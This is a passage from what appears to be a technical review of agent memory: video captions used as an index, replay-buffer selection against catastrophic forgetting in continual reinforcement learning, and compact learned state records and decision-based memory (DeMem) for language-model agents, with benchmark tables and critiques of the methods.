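*Blending Complementary Memory Systems in Hybrid Quadratic-Linear Transformers* (2025) tests a related fixed-size state on a task where Lampinen and colleagues reported 97 percent success. The agent sees a colour, collects apples for 750 steps and must then pick the same colour. Full attention over all 780 steps beat the fixed-size state, but adding attention over just 64 steps to the state nearly closed the gap. The colour is far outside that window by the end, so the window probably helps by holding recent details that the state would otherwise have to store.

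### Captions as an index to video

Many video systems summarise each part of a recording in words. *FindingDory* (Yadav, Ali and colleagues, 2025) gave models a household robot's recordings of 400 to 3,500 frames and asked for a frame showing where the robot should go, for instance to an object it had not touched the day before. The system that chose from written summaries of video chunks did worst. It performed only the first half of HCAM's search, since it never went back to the images. GPT-4o, which saw a sample of the frames, succeeded in 27.3 percent of tasks, and a smaller model trained for this purpose succeeded in about 50 percent. Models without this training often did worse when given more frames, while the trained model improved with longer videos.

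Captions did better in Liang, Xie and colleagues' *CapMem* (2026), which has 1,000 multiple-choice questions about 33.7 hours of video from wearable cameras. On videos longer than 20 minutes, 10 of 12 models answered more accurately from their own captions of 30-second segments than from the video. On shorter videos, captions generally did worse. Overall, GPT-5.2 scored 52.0 percent with captions and 37.3 percent with video. The setup gave captions an advantage, because a model could caption every second of an hour-long video but could view at most 768 of its 3,600 frames at once. When six models used the same frames for captioning as for direct viewing, captions still led by 3.2 points on the long videos. For these models, losing detail did less harm than having to read a long series of images, so models that read video better could reverse the result.

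Liang and colleagues also used the captions as an index. The model searched the text for promising moments and then checked a few frames from the video, which raised accuracy by up to 5.3 points. HCAM works the same way but searches averaged vectors instead of sentences. Both methods can miss details that the summaries leave out. If a caption omits the wallet, for example, the model can't use that caption to find the moment when the wallet appears.

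Some questions require information from several moments in a recording. In Wang, Zhang and colleagues' *EgoMemReason* (2026), which uses week-long recordings, a question depends on an average of 5.1 video segments. If a search had an independent 90 percent chance of finding each of five segments, it would find all five only 59 percent of the time. The best of 17 systems answered 39.6 percent of the questions correctly, and neither captions nor many more frames consistently improved results.

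Accuracy alone cannot distinguish a failed search from a failure to read the evidence correctly. *EgoCITE* (2026) measures the two separately on another set of questions about long recordings. Depending on the model, it found the right evidence but answered wrongly in 9 to 11 percent of cases, and answered correctly without the marked evidence in 13 to 15 percent. Better summaries could not have fixed those wrong answers, and counting those correct answers as successful searches overstates how well the search worked.

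All the methods that return to the original frames have to store them. *Advancing Omnimodal Embodied Agents from Isolated Skills to Everyday Physical Autonomy* (2026) describes a robot memory that uses less space. It divides the planning history where something changes, such as at the end of a subtask, and replaces the observations in each segment with a summary based on key frames. The planning history then grows with the number of events instead of the number of steps. Dividing at events should also produce more coherent summaries than HCAM's fixed chunks do, since a fixed chunk can split a dance in two. But if the robot keeps no other copy of the observations, even a search that finds the right event can return only what the summary contains.

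## Choosing which experience to store for replay

The memories described in the previous section help an agent choose its next action. A replay buffer instead stores experience for the agent to train on again, so that its network keeps what it learned earlier. Because the buffer has a fixed size, a long-lived agent must discard most of its experience, usually without knowing which tasks will return.

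### Why networks forget

When a network trains on a new task, it can overwrite what it learned on earlier ones, even if it has room for all of them. *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, among the main challenges of the field.

Suppose a network has two weights, w₁ and w₂, which both start at zero. In task A its output is w₁ + w₂ and should be 2. In task B its output is w₁ alone and should be 0. Training on A raises both weights to 1. Training on B then lowers w₁ to 0, so the output for A falls from 2 to 1. Weights of 0 and 2 would solve both tasks, but examples from B alone never change w₂. If the agent mixes old examples from A into its training on B, training reaches these weights.

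In rehearsal, every old example in a training batch takes the place of a new one. Researchers call this the trade-off between stability (keeping old skills) and plasticity (the ability to learn new ones).

### What a fixed buffer keeps

Most agents use a first-in-first-out buffer. According to *Endpoint Replay* (Panahi, Ashrafi and Du, 2026), this buffer usually still holds the one million most recent transitions, as in DQN, an early method that combined Q-learning with deep networks.

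Suppose an agent spends a million steps on each of ten tasks and its buffer holds 500,000 steps. A first-in-first-out buffer then contains only the second half of the tenth task. With reservoir sampling, the agent keeps a random sample of all its steps. Once the buffer is full, it stores the t-th step with probability 500,000/t, replacing a random old step. After ten million steps, every step has the same 5 percent chance of being in the buffer, which leaves about 50,000 steps of each task. After a hundred tasks, there would be about 5,000 of each.

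*Selective Experience Replay for Lifelong Learning* (Isele and Cosgun, 2018) compared reservoir sampling with three other rules for choosing which experiences to store. A simulated car learned to cross five kinds of intersection in turn, with 10,000 training experiences on each. With only a first-in-first-out buffer of 1,000 experiences, the car forgot earlier intersections. Isele and Cosgun then added a long-term store.

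| Rule | Experiences it keeps | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise | those where the value estimate was most wrong | catastrophic |
| Reward | those followed by the largest total reward or penalty | catastrophic |
| Distribution matching | a random sample (reservoir) | prevented |
| Coverage | those with the fewest similar experiences in the store | prevented |

Isele and Cosgun suggest that selecting by surprise fails because surprising experiences are ones the network has not yet learned, so they are a poor record of what it knows. Keeping the least surprising experiences did not work well either. Selecting by reward leaves out the steps that led to the reward. Isele and Cosgun kept a small buffer of recent experiences alongside the long-term store because few new experiences enter the store once it is old, and the car learned less well from the store alone.

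Selecting by surprise worked relatively well in their test on handwritten digits, where there is no reward. *SuRe* (2025) also proposes it for language models that keep learning from new text, so the case against surprise may apply only to reinforcement learning.

Reservoir sampling stores experience from each task in proportion to the task's length, so a short task gets little space even if it matters. When the car trained for 2,000 steps on one intersection and 25,000 on another, the coverage rule preserved the first skill better than reservoir sampling did. But coverage does not reliably prevent forgetting. In *The Effectiveness of World Models for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Kessler, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2022) gave an agent 0.4 million steps in one game level and 2.4 million in another, with a buffer of 0.4 million, and the agent forgot the first level under both rules.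 Coverage also depends on a measure of similarity. In another of their experiments, the coverage rule kept few episodes of the second task because they resembled those of the first.

If the agent knows when tasks change, it can divide the replay buffer equally among them. *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026) does this for robot models, with a total budget equal to 20 percent of one task's episodes when all tasks are the same size. With 100 episodes per task, the robot keeps 20 episodes after the first task, 4 from each after five tasks and 2 from each after ten. The rule keeps at least one episode per task, so the buffer grows beyond 20 tasks.

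Large pretrained models may need less careful selection of what to store. *Memory Anchors for Continual Robot Learning* (2026) cites recent work in which simple replay largely eliminated forgetting in large pretrained robot models, but the paper also finds that how well replay works depends on which data the robot keeps. In image classification, *Leveraging Complementary Embeddings for Replay Selection in Continual Learning with Small Buffers* (Yanowsky and Weinshall, 2026) reports that its selection rule gains most over others when memory is very limited.

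### Agents that practise in imagination

Kessler and colleagues studied replay in DreamerV2, an agent that trains a world model on its replay buffer and then trains its policy on sequences the model generates. As long as the world model still predicts an old task accurately, the agent can keep training on that task without returning to it.

In Kessler and colleagues' first experiment, the agent spent 0.75 million steps on each of three small grid worlds. It got worse at the one that requires unlocking a door, but showed no forgetting on average. Its buffer held 2 million of the 2.25 million steps, so the experiment barely tested the effect of limited memory. A harder experiment used four tasks from MiniHack, a set of dungeon worlds, with a million steps per task and room for a million in the buffer. By the end, a first-in-first-out buffer held only the last task. Reservoir sampling reliably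 reduced forgetting. Coverage also reduced it, but its effects on performance were inconsistent. They named the agent with reservoir sampling Continual-Dreamer.

A larger buffer isn't always better. In a sequence of eight MiniHack tasks, increasing the buffer reduced forgetting, but the agent then failed to learn the tasks that were hardest to explore. Old experience can also conflict with the current task. When Kessler and colleagues moved the goal in an otherwise unchanged grid world, the stored episodes still showed a reward in the old place, and all but one of the runs they show solved only one of the two versions. A more representative sample of the past would not fix this. One alternative, described in *ARROW* (Alyahya, Al Siyabi and colleagues, 2026), is a "local forgetting" buffer, which discards old samples close to newly observed states instead of the oldest samples.

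### A short-term and a long-term buffer

Yang, Kuhlmann and Kowadlo (2024), in *Augmenting Replay in World Models for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, gave DreamerV3 two buffers of 262,144 observations each. One holds the most recent experience, and the other is a reservoir of 512 chunks, each 512 steps long. Storing chunks prevents a few long episodes from filling the reservoir. Each training batch comes from one of the buffers, chosen at random. They compared this agent, called WMAR, with DreamerV3 using a single first-in-first-out buffer of the same total size.

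Scores are scaled so that random play gets 0 and an agent trained on that task alone gets 1. Forgetting is the average drop in score from the end of training on a task to the end of the whole sequence. Forward transfer compares the average score while learning a task with that of an agent learning it from scratch, so −0.4 means 40 percent lower. On four Atari games, WMAR forgot less than DreamerV3 (0.071 versus 0.665) but had worse forward transfer (−0.392 versus 1.049). By the end, only about an eighth of WMAR's training data came from the first game. With ten games, that share would be a twentieth.

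On variants of CoinRun, a platform game, both agents kept their old skills. Forgetting was −0.077 for WMAR and −0.019 for DreamerV3, so both improved slightly on earlier variants. Forward transfer was about 0.3 for both.

*ARROW* follows up on this work, using six Atari games and six CoinRun variants. The figures are medians over five runs, and the final average covers all six tasks.

| Tasks | Agent | Forgetting | Forward transfer | Final average |
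|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari | ARROW | 0.115 | −0.190 | 0.553 |
| Atari | DreamerV3 | 2.263 | 0.612 | −0.029 |
| Atari, reverse order | ARROW | 0.264 | −0.092 | 0.811 |
| Atari, reverse order | DreamerV3 | 0.893 | −0.299 | 0.012 |
| CoinRun | ARROW | 0.154 | 0.257 | 0.672 |
| CoinRun | DreamerV3 | 0.416 | 0.503 | 0.847 |
| CoinRun, reverse order | ARROW | −0.062 | 0.449 | 1.121 |
| CoinRun, reverse order | DreamerV3 | 0.340 | 0.578 | 0.888 |

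On Atari, DreamerV3 ended at about the level of random play, so the long-term buffer made a large difference. The twentyfold reduction in forgetting in the first task order is partly due to DreamerV3's unusually high scores in one game, Frostbite, which left its performance further to fall. In the reverse order, the reduction is about threefold. On CoinRun, DreamerV3 forgot more in the first order but still finished with the higher average because it had initially learned the tasks better. A forgetting score therefore means little without a measure of how well the agent learned. A third agent, which had no world model, had a fairly good forgetting score of 0.192 on Atari, but only because it had learned almost nothing.

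The long-term buffer also helped when the agent returned to Atari games it had already trained on. Alyahya and colleagues split each game's training into two visits, with all the other games in between. ARROW's score at the end of the second visit was 2.45 times its score at the end of the first, whereas DreamerV3 reached only 73 percent of its earlier score. They acknowledge that the first visits may have been too short for the agents to learn the games fully, in which case part of ARROW's gain comes from ordinary extra training.

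They also varied the long-term buffer's share of the memory. In the first order of Atari games, raising it from 25 to 75 percent cut forgetting from 0.341 to 0.019, but forward transfer fell from −0.087 to −0.470. Most differences between the splits were no larger than those between runs, and in the first CoinRun order the smallest long-term share did best. The researchers also scaled each Atari game's rewards using results from separate training on that game, which a lifelong agent would not have.

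### Dropping the steps in between

Reservoir sampling can fail if the agent stores isolated transitions. Panahi and colleagues attribute this to how DQN updates a state's value, which is by adding the reward to its own estimate of the next state's value. A buffer that keeps every transition also holds the one that starts from the next state, so training corrects that estimate too. The estimate goes uncorrected when thinning the buffer removes that transition.

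Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 per step for ten more steps and then nothing. At γ = 0.99 the true value is 9.6. If the buffer contains only the first of these transitions, and the network gives the next state nearly the same value because it looks similar, training pushes the estimate towards the solution of Q = 1 + 0.99Q, which is 100.

Endpoint Replay instead merges ten steps into one stored transition, which holds the first state and action, the discounted sum of the ten rewards, and the state and action where the next stored transition begins. Because the transitions are chained this way, every value the agent relies on is also updated. In a test on recorded play from Pinball, a game about steering a ball around obstacles, learning from chained transitions produced correct values, while learning from the same number of isolated ones made the estimates diverge.

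The merged rewards come from older and usually worse policies, so they tend to understate what the agent could now achieve. Panahi and colleagues therefore give more weight to outcomes that are better than expected. In a highly random environment, this would credit the agent's policy for lucky outcomes, so they advise against using the method there.

The experiment compared the method with a standard buffer of a million transitions on 12 Atari games. With 100,000 transitions, the method did better in six games, tied in one and did slightly worse in five. With 20,000, it matched or beat the standard buffer in five games. A reservoir of isolated transitions did poorly at both sizes. WMAR's reservoir stores runs of 512 consecutive steps, so this result does not contradict those for world models. The experiment shows that a buffer can be much smaller, but it did not test whether the smaller buffer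 prevents forgetting across tasks, because the agents learned each game separately.

### Storing codes or a generator

An agent can also store its network's internal codes in place of images. ARROW's images have 64 × 64 pixels in three colours, or 12,288 bytes each. Its world model describes each one with 32 variables that can take 32 values, which is 160 bits, or 20 bytes. Its 524,288 stored observations take up 6.4 GB as images and would take up about 10 MB as codes. (ARROW itself keeps the images.)

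Like HCAM's stored chunks, these codes go stale if the encoder keeps learning. The pattern that stood for a door last month may stand for a ladder today. If the agent had kept the original image, it could compute a new code. *Latent Replay for Real-Time Continual Learning* (2019) calls this the "aging effect" and slows learning in the layers that produce the codes, while the layers above learn at full speed. Slowing those layers restricts what the agent can learn later. In *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (2026), forcing a network to keep an old representation unchanged reduced its ability to learn later tasks. *CARES* (2026) avoids stale codes in a narrower role, using a frozen, pretrained encoder only to compare examples when choosing which to keep.

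Generative replay replaces stored experience with a model that can generate more of it. Some versions still keep part of the original experience. *Map-based Experience Replay* (2023) describes an earlier method that stores each episode's actions, rewards and first state, and uses a model to predict the later states. Errors can build up over a long episode because each predicted state depends on the one before.

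The generator is also a network and can forget earlier tasks. One remedy is to retrain it on its own samples together with new data, as in *Knowledge Retention for Continual Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), but losses can accumulate because each round relies on samples from the previous round's generator. If every round preserved 95 percent of the generator's information about the first task, 63 percent would remain after nine more tasks.

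Recent work applies generative replay to robots. According to *Data-Free Continual Learning for World Action Model with Rectified Generative Replay* (2026), two closely related methods, REGEN and Dream Rehearsal, start each generated sequence from a real observation. The paper's own method stores no data from earlier tasks. It generates sequences from those tasks' instructions alone, then corrects them without using rewards or training another model.

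### Learning without a buffer

A streaming agent trains on each transition once and then discards it, so its memory use stays constant however long it runs. Early reinforcement learning worked this way, but with deep networks a single noisy experience can cause an update large enough to ruin the policy. According to *Streaming Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability with Real-Time Recurrent Learning* (2026), work from 2024 made streaming stable by limiting step sizes and rescaling observations, rewards and the network's internal signals. The 2026 paper extends this approach to agents that cannot see the full state, while keeping memory use constant.

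Many streaming agents also keep an eligibility trace, a fading record of how much each weight contributed to recent value estimates or actions. When a reward arrives, the agent adjusts the weights in proportion to their traces. This connects rewards only to the recent past. If the trace fades by a fifth at every step, about 11 percent of a contribution remains after ten steps.

Vitchutripop, Quarles and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning*, tested streaming on a simulated four-legged robot that had already learned to walk to a goal. After 500,000 steps in familiar conditions, the robot had 1.5 million steps to adapt to an abrupt change. The table gives success rates in percent for the streaming variant with the highest peak in each case. PPO is a standard method that collects a batch of fresh experience for each update.

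| Change | Before adapting | Streaming, peak | Streaming, average | PPO, peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One leg stuck | 6 | 97 | 75 | 41 |
| Goals moved sideways | 0 | 85 | 44 | 6 |
| Slippery floor | 0 | 68 | 28 | 0 |

The peaks overstate performance, because each is the best of about 150 tests during adaptation. The slippery floor had a friction coefficient of −1.8, which no real floor can have. PPO does not keep old experience either, so the comparison shows that frequent small updates can beat batch updates, not that a replay buffer is unnecessary. The optimiser mattered a great deal. With Adam, the usual choice, the streaming robot with the stuck leg peaked at 19 percent.

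Streaming did less well in tasks that involved handling objects. A robot arm pushing a cube to a new goal reached 78 percent success, then fell to about 20 percent. A humanoid with impaired joints improved only from 8 to 25 percent.

Using each experience only once also wastes information when experience is scarce. In *Squeezing More from the Stream*, Nilaksh, Clavaud and colleagues (2026) extract more from each experience by also training the agent to predict its own future internal representations. Their agent outperformed earlier streaming methods on Atari and two other sets of games while training on a few CPU cores.

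Vitchutripop and colleagues did not test whether the robot could still walk normally after adapting to a stuck leg. Under the objective of Kumar and colleagues, losing that skill carries no penalty if the leg is never repaired. If it is repaired, the robot has no old experience to replay and must relearn the skill from whatever its weights have retained.

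## A short running record in place of a language-model agent's full history

A language-model agent usually keeps the same weights while it works, so whatever it learns during a task has to be in the text it reads. In the standard design, the model receives a task, writes an action such as "open drawer 1" and gets back a sentence describing the result. The agent adds the action and result to its prompt and rereads the whole prompt before the next action. Its agent state is therefore the full text of the interaction. This text contains everything the agent has seen, but it grows at every step, and the model has to find the useful parts again each time.

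In *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026) replace the agent's full text history with a short running record and test whether the same model still completes its tasks.

### One update per step

The record s changes at every step according to

sₜ = φ(sₜ₋₁, oₜ, aₜ₋₁),

where oₜ is the new observation and aₜ₋₁ the action that led to it. The record starts empty, and the agent discards each observation after the update. The task description stays in the prompt separately. The update rule φ is an ordinary Python program, so running it requires no extra calls to a model.

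One learned program handles household tasks in which the agent must find an object and put it somewhere else. The table shows the main fields of the program's record, with invented entries for an agent looking for a mug.

| Field | Still searching | After seeing the mug |
|---|---|---|
| Current location | shelf 2 | cabinet 1 |
| Places searched | drawer 1, shelf 1, shelf 2 | drawer 1, shelf 1, shelf 2, cabinet 1 |
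| Places left to search | cabinet 1, cabinet 2 | none |
| Location of the target | unknown | cabinet 1 |
| Item held | nothing | nothing |
| Phase | search | pick up |

Once the agent has found the mug, the program empties the list of places left to search, because this task no longer needs it.

### Preserving success instead of behaviour

Chittepu and colleagues call a record sufficient if the agent succeeds at least 90 percent as often with it as with the full history. The agent doesn't have to take the same actions, since it can also find the mug by searching the shelves before the drawers. This requirement is even looser than the classical criteria for merging states, which at least preserve the best action. Chittepu and colleagues prove that a record also preserves success if it keeps the agent's action probabilities close enough to those with the full history. The smallest record that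 preserves success is therefore no larger than the smallest one that preserves behaviour, and it may be much smaller.

Among programs that meet the 90 percent requirement, the search maximises

success rate − 0.0005 × average number of input tokens.

A hundred tokens thus count as much as 5 percentage points of success rate. Suppose the full-history agent succeeds in all 12 training episodes. A program that also succeeds in all 12 but uses 250 tokens scores 0.875. A program that fails once but uses only 80 tokens scores 0.877, so the search ranks it higher. The search rejects any program that fails twice, however few tokens it uses.

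The search works by evolution, with a language model writing the variants:

1. Start with a simple program that just collects the history.
2. Pick one or two good programs from the current population. Have the model modify the one, or combine the two.
3. Run the agent with the new program on the training episodes.
4. If the program falls short, have a model compare its episodes with those of the full-history agent and identify the missing information. Repair the program, up to three times.
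5. Add the best version to the population and repeat.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna played every role, including the agent. The first program it wrote met the requirements for only two of the ten kinds of task. Over the ten searches, the best program so far improved 26 times, and 16 of these improvements came only after a repair.

### Ten kinds of task

The tests used ALFWorld, a text-based household simulator, and ScienceWorld, a similar simulator of school science experiments. Chittepu and colleagues ran a separate search for each kind of task and tested the result on new instances. Success rates in the table are averages over three runs.

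| Task | Test instances | Input tokens, full history | Input tokens, record | Success, full history | Success, record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move an object | 47 | 281 | 82 (−71%) | 99% | 96% |
| Examine an object under a lamp | 19 | 296 | 247 (−17%) | 98% | 100% |
| Clean and move | 46 | 519 | 245 (−53%) | 70% | 73% |
| Heat and move | 27 | 555 | 172 (−69%) | 78% | 85% |
| Cool and move | 34 | 561 | 167 (−70%) | 75% | 73% |
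| Move two objects | 29 | 430 | 402 (−7%) | 92% | 89% |
| Science: lifespans | 12 | 260 | 136 (−48%) | 86% | 92% |
| Science: forces | 12 | 394 | 412 (+5%) | 64% | 69% |
| Science: classification | 16 | 395 | 169 (−57%) | 44% | 46% |
| Science: genetics | 12 | 401 | 247 (−38%) | 69% | 86% |

Over all 254 instances, the agent succeeded 1.7 percentage points more often with the record (95 percent confidence interval −1.8 to +5.3), so if the record lowers the average success rate at all, the loss is probably small. The evidence for any single kind of task is much weaker, because with 12 instances, one more failure in a run lowers the success rate by 8 points.

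The "forces" tasks show how large the noise can be. The search found nothing better than storing the last 40 steps, and episodes last at most 40 steps, so the record contains the whole interaction. Yet in the first run, the agent succeeded 75 percent of the time with this record and 42 percent with the ordinary history. In two further runs with the ordinary history, it scored 92 and 58 percent. For moving two objects, the best program also just stored the last 40 steps. These tasks may not need the full history, since a longer search might have found a shorter record.

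A short record's content matters as well as its length. Chittepu and colleagues instead gave the agent only its most recent steps, using about as many tokens as the record. Its success rate was 10 points lower on average than with the record. For moving an object, it was 25.5 points lower, because only the last two steps fit and the agent couldn't tell which drawers it had already opened.

A record saves more tokens in longer episodes, because the full history grows by 24 to 36 tokens per step in these tasks. In one BabyAI task, the agent searches nine rooms for an object and may take up to 576 steps. The learned record holds the agent's estimated position and heading, where it last saw the target, nearby doors and recent failed moves. Using this record instead of the full history cut average input by 95 percent, from 3,967 tokens to 218.

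The effect on success in BabyAI is less clear. Chittepu and colleagues report no detectable drop in success, because an exact test on 50 paired episodes gave p = 0.18. But with 50 pairs, a p-value of 0.18 is possible only if one agent solved at least five more episodes than the other, a gap of at least 10 percentage points. They don't report the success rates or which agent did better.

### Hiding parts of the record

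Chittepu and colleagues tested which fields the agent needs by hiding one group of fields at a time from the model, while the program kept updating the full record. They did this for the eight kinds of task with structured records.

| Hidden information | Change in success, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Progress through the task | −36.1 |
| Recent observations | −29.3 |
| Places already searched | −29.1 |
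| Objects and containers | −15.5 |
| Last action and its result | −10.0 |
| Items held | −8.5 |
| Current location | −5.2 |
| Goal | +0.5 |

Hiding the goal made no difference because the prompt already states it. In the cleaning tasks, hiding the marks that show which objects are clean cut success from 73 to 4 percent. The agent found the right object and then went on cleaning it until time ran out.

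How often the model mentions a field is a poor guide to the field's importance. In ALFWorld, only 2.4 percent of the model's references to the record concerned progress, yet hiding progress hurt the agent's performance the most. Deleting the least-mentioned fields could therefore make the agent perform much worse.

The test can also understate the importance of a field whose content appears elsewhere in the record. *Beyond Marginal Influence* (Subrahmanyam and Choudhary, 2026) gives the example of two approvals, either of which permits an action. Removing one changes nothing, so each looks unnecessary, but removing both changes the decision. In the paper's artificial tasks, testing each item separately and keeping only those whose removal changed the decision retained enough information in 67 percent of cases. Removing items in groups, and checking after each removal that the decision had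 not changed, retained enough in every case. Such overlap may partly explain why hiding the current location had only a small effect, because the list of searched places and the latest observation often reveal where the agent is.

### A record for tasks known in advance

The learned programs are specialized. The one for moving objects looks for phrases such as "you arrive at" in the simulator's replies, so a change of wording could break it. It did work in rooms that were not used in the search, which made up 134 of the 202 ALFWorld test instances. Success there was 1.5 points lower than with the full history, well within the margin of error.

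The programs also worked fairly well with a different model. When Qwen-3.5-397B used them unchanged in ALFWorld, its success rate was 1.5 points lower than with its full history (interval −5.9 to +2.5). In the lamp tasks, however, its success rate fell from 95 to 84 percent, so a record that is sufficient for one model may leave out information important for another.

A new kind of task is a bigger problem for a lifelong agent. Suppose the agent has put away the mug, and its next task is to fetch a book that it saw earlier in drawer 1. The record lists drawer 1 only as searched, so the agent has to look for the book again. Preserved success tests only what the agent needed for the tasks in the search, so it does not reward keeping information that only a later task would use.

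The agent could run a new search, but this takes many practice episodes and a full-history agent for comparison. For moving objects, writing and repairing programs took 2.0 million tokens. The record saves 199 tokens per action, so it makes up for those tokens after about 10,000 actions, not counting the 768 practice episodes. In BabyAI, the search took 8.6 million tokens and the record saves about 1.8 million per episode, so it makes up for the search after five episodes, again not counting practice. The method therefore suits an agent that performs the same kind of long task many times.

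*PABU* (Jiang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) trains the model to maintain its own record, which avoids writing a separate program for each task. At each step, the model decides whether to keep the latest observation, describes its current stage of progress and chooses an action. The record also lists the actions already tried at this stage so that the model doesn't repeat them. Across eight text-based environments, the agent completed 81.0 percent of tasks, 23.9 percent better than the best earlier models that used the full history, and needed 9.5 steps on average instead of 13.0. Part of this gain probably comes from replacing wasted actions in training with the next useful one, which would help an agent with any kind of memory.

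### When two histories can share a memory

Chittepu and colleagues judge a record by the outcome of the whole task. *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* instead evaluates memory by how much reward each decision loses compared with the best decision the agent could make with the full history. It also studies how few distinct memory states an agent needs.

An agent with K memory states sorts all possible histories into K groups and gives one answer per group for each query. The memory's distortion is the largest loss over all histories. Plotting the lowest possible distortion against K gives an analogue of the rate–distortion curve, with the number of states in place of bits.

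A group of histories can share a memory state with a loss of at most ε if and only if some single answer is within ε of the best one after every history in the group. This is the main theorem, called the "exact forgetting boundary", and it follows almost directly from the definitions, since one state allows only one answer. The theorem is useful because it rules out similarity as the criterion for sharing a state. Two nearly identical conversations need separate states if a late change of plan in one of them alters the answer.

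Checking histories in pairs is not enough. Suppose a user asks where to book dinner, and three restaurants each suit the user after some histories but not others. The agent earns a reward of 1 for suggesting a suitable restaurant and 0 for an unsuitable one.

| | Restaurant A | Restaurant B | Restaurant C |
|---|---|---|---|
| History 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| History 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| History 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

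Any two of the three histories have a suitable restaurant in common, so they can share a state without loss. But no restaurant suits all three, so grouping them into one state gives a distortion of 1, while using two states gives a distortion of 0. Finding the best grouping is NP-complete, even if the agent knows every reward.

The paper also gives a lower bound on the number of states. If there are K + 1 histories and no two share an answer within 2ε of the best, then K states are too few to keep the loss within ε. The proof works with ε in place of 2ε, so the result is somewhat stronger than stated.

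This theory leaves out much of what makes lifelong memory hard. It treats each decision as independent, so an answer never affects what the agent sees next. The agent also sees the query and the full history before it picks a memory state, so something must still store that history. Chittepu and colleagues' agent, by contrast, discards each observation before it knows what will come next.

### Splitting a memory only after a conflict

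The paper's algorithm, DeMem, learns the groups from experience. In its theoretical form, it works as follows:

1. Put all contexts (pairs of a history and a query) in one group.
2. Try every answer in every context often enough to get reliable bounds on its reward.
3. Mark two contexts as conflicting if the bounds show that no shared answer is within ε of the best for both.
4. Divide the contexts into at most K groups, keeping conflicting ones apart. A fast approximate method replaces the search for the best division.
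5. Use these groups for a while, learning which answer works best in each, then repeat from step 3 with the new data.

The bound on total reward lost over T decisions has three parts: the loss from merging contexts, the loss from learning the best answer for each group, and the loss from the trials in step 2. The last part can be very large. With 100 contexts, four possible answers and typical settings (a precision of 0.1 and a 5 percent chance of error), the algorithm would still be running these trials after ten million decisions. For a lifelong agent whose history never repeats exactly, every context is new, so the bound provides no guarantee.

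The version for language models therefore replaces repeated trials with a direct comparison. Each memory state is a "slot" containing a short text summary, and the model answers each question from one slot. To test whether two questions conflict, the system has the model answer both from each of several candidate slots and scores the answers against the correct ones. If every candidate leads to a clearly worse answer to at least one of the questions, the system splits the slot. When all K slots are in use, it leaves further conflicts unresolved.

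### Results on long conversations

The main tests consisted of questions about long conversations and used two small, now dated models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. Language models graded the answers. Mnemis, the strongest competing system, searches a hierarchy of linked memories. The figures are percentages of the maximum score.

| System | LoCoMo, 4o-mini | LoCoMo, 4.1-mini | LongMemEval, 4o-mini | LongMemEval, 4.1-mini |
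|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 68.1 | 76.3 | 52.7 | 62.9 |
| Retrieval by similarity | 63.7 | 69.3 | 65.0 | 70.1 |
| Mnemis | 88.8 | 90.6 | 83.5 | 87.2 |
| DeMem | 91.1 | 92.0 | 85.3 | 89.6 |

DeMem leads Mnemis by 1.4 to 2.4 points, but the standard deviation of its own scores between runs was about 4 points. LoCoMo is also too unreliable to settle such a small difference. *We audited LoCoMo* (2026), by Penfield Labs, a firm that makes memory products, reports errors in 99 of the 1,540 reference answers, so a perfect system would score about 93.6 percent. A model that marked answers also accepted 63 percent of deliberately wrong answers that were vague but on topic. *Ground Truth First* (2026) notes that the audit's materials are public and reproducible. In DeMem's own check of 150 real answers, human judges agreed with the models' marks 91 percent of the time, so marking is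 probably less of a problem for ordinary answers.

DeMem has another advantage in this comparison because it uses the correct answers to decide when to split a slot. The models that give this feedback are separate from those that mark the final answers, but the paper doesn't describe a separate set of questions for the feedback. On LoCoMo with an open model, Qwen2.5-14B, DeMem scored 49.0 percent, while two competing methods that also train their memory policies scored 46.6 and 45.0. When the experimenters reversed 20 percent of the feedback, DeMem's score with GPT-4o-mini fell only from 91.1 to 88.9.

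The evidence against similarity as a guide is stronger. Across 1,000 pairs of LoCoMo questions, the similarity of the associated conversation passages hardly predicted whether one short memory could answer both questions (0.548, where guessing gives 0.5). With the same amount of text, retrieval by similarity found 66 percent of the relevant evidence and DeMem found 83 percent. In a more direct test, replacing only the selection step of a standard retrieval system with DeMem's raised the score from 63.7 to 72.5. That is about a third of the gap to the full DeMem system, so the rest must come largely from what DeMem stores.

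DeMem rarely split a slot, doing so in 4.6 percent of its assignments to slots. On a subset with marked evidence, 85 percent of its splits separated questions that needed different evidence, but it missed 37 percent of the cases that needed such a split.

MemoryArena tests connected tasks, such as shopping and travel planning, over several sessions. DeMem completed 24 percent of these tasks on average, compared with 20 percent for retrieval systems and 16 percent for an agent with the full history. Deciding what matters for action may therefore help with more than question answering, but DeMem still failed most of the tasks.

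### The right decision without the evidence

*MemCredit* (2026) applies a similar principle to agents that use websites, evaluating each memory by whether the agent would make worse decisions without it. It achieved the highest task score in its tests while using 152 tokens of memory per decision, about a quarter of what retrieval methods used.

A shortened memory can lead to the same decision but omit the reasons for it. Subrahmanyam and Choudhary had four models of 12 to 70 billion parameters make yes-or-no decisions from 16 stored items, then removed items as long as the decision stayed the same. The remaining items always led to the original decision, even when it was wrong, but they included the evidence the task required in only 59 to 85 percent of cases, depending on the model. The missing evidence may not matter for an agent that faces one decision, but a lifelong agent may need it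 when a rule changes or someone asks for an explanation.

DeMem's theory also covers rewards that occasionally change abruptly. To handle these changes, the agent restarts at fixed intervals, clearing all statistics and putting everything back into a single group. It then has to rediscover every conflict, including those the change did not affect.

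## Summaries against a complete searchable log

The programs that Chittepu and colleagues evolved work because each agent repeats one kind of task. Coding and research agents face more varied work, so they usually keep the full text of what they have done until it nearly fills the model's context window. The model then writes a summary, and the agent replaces the old text with it and continues working. This is called compaction, and agent software such as Claude Code and DeepSeek Harness supports it, according to *CompAct-Bench* (2026).

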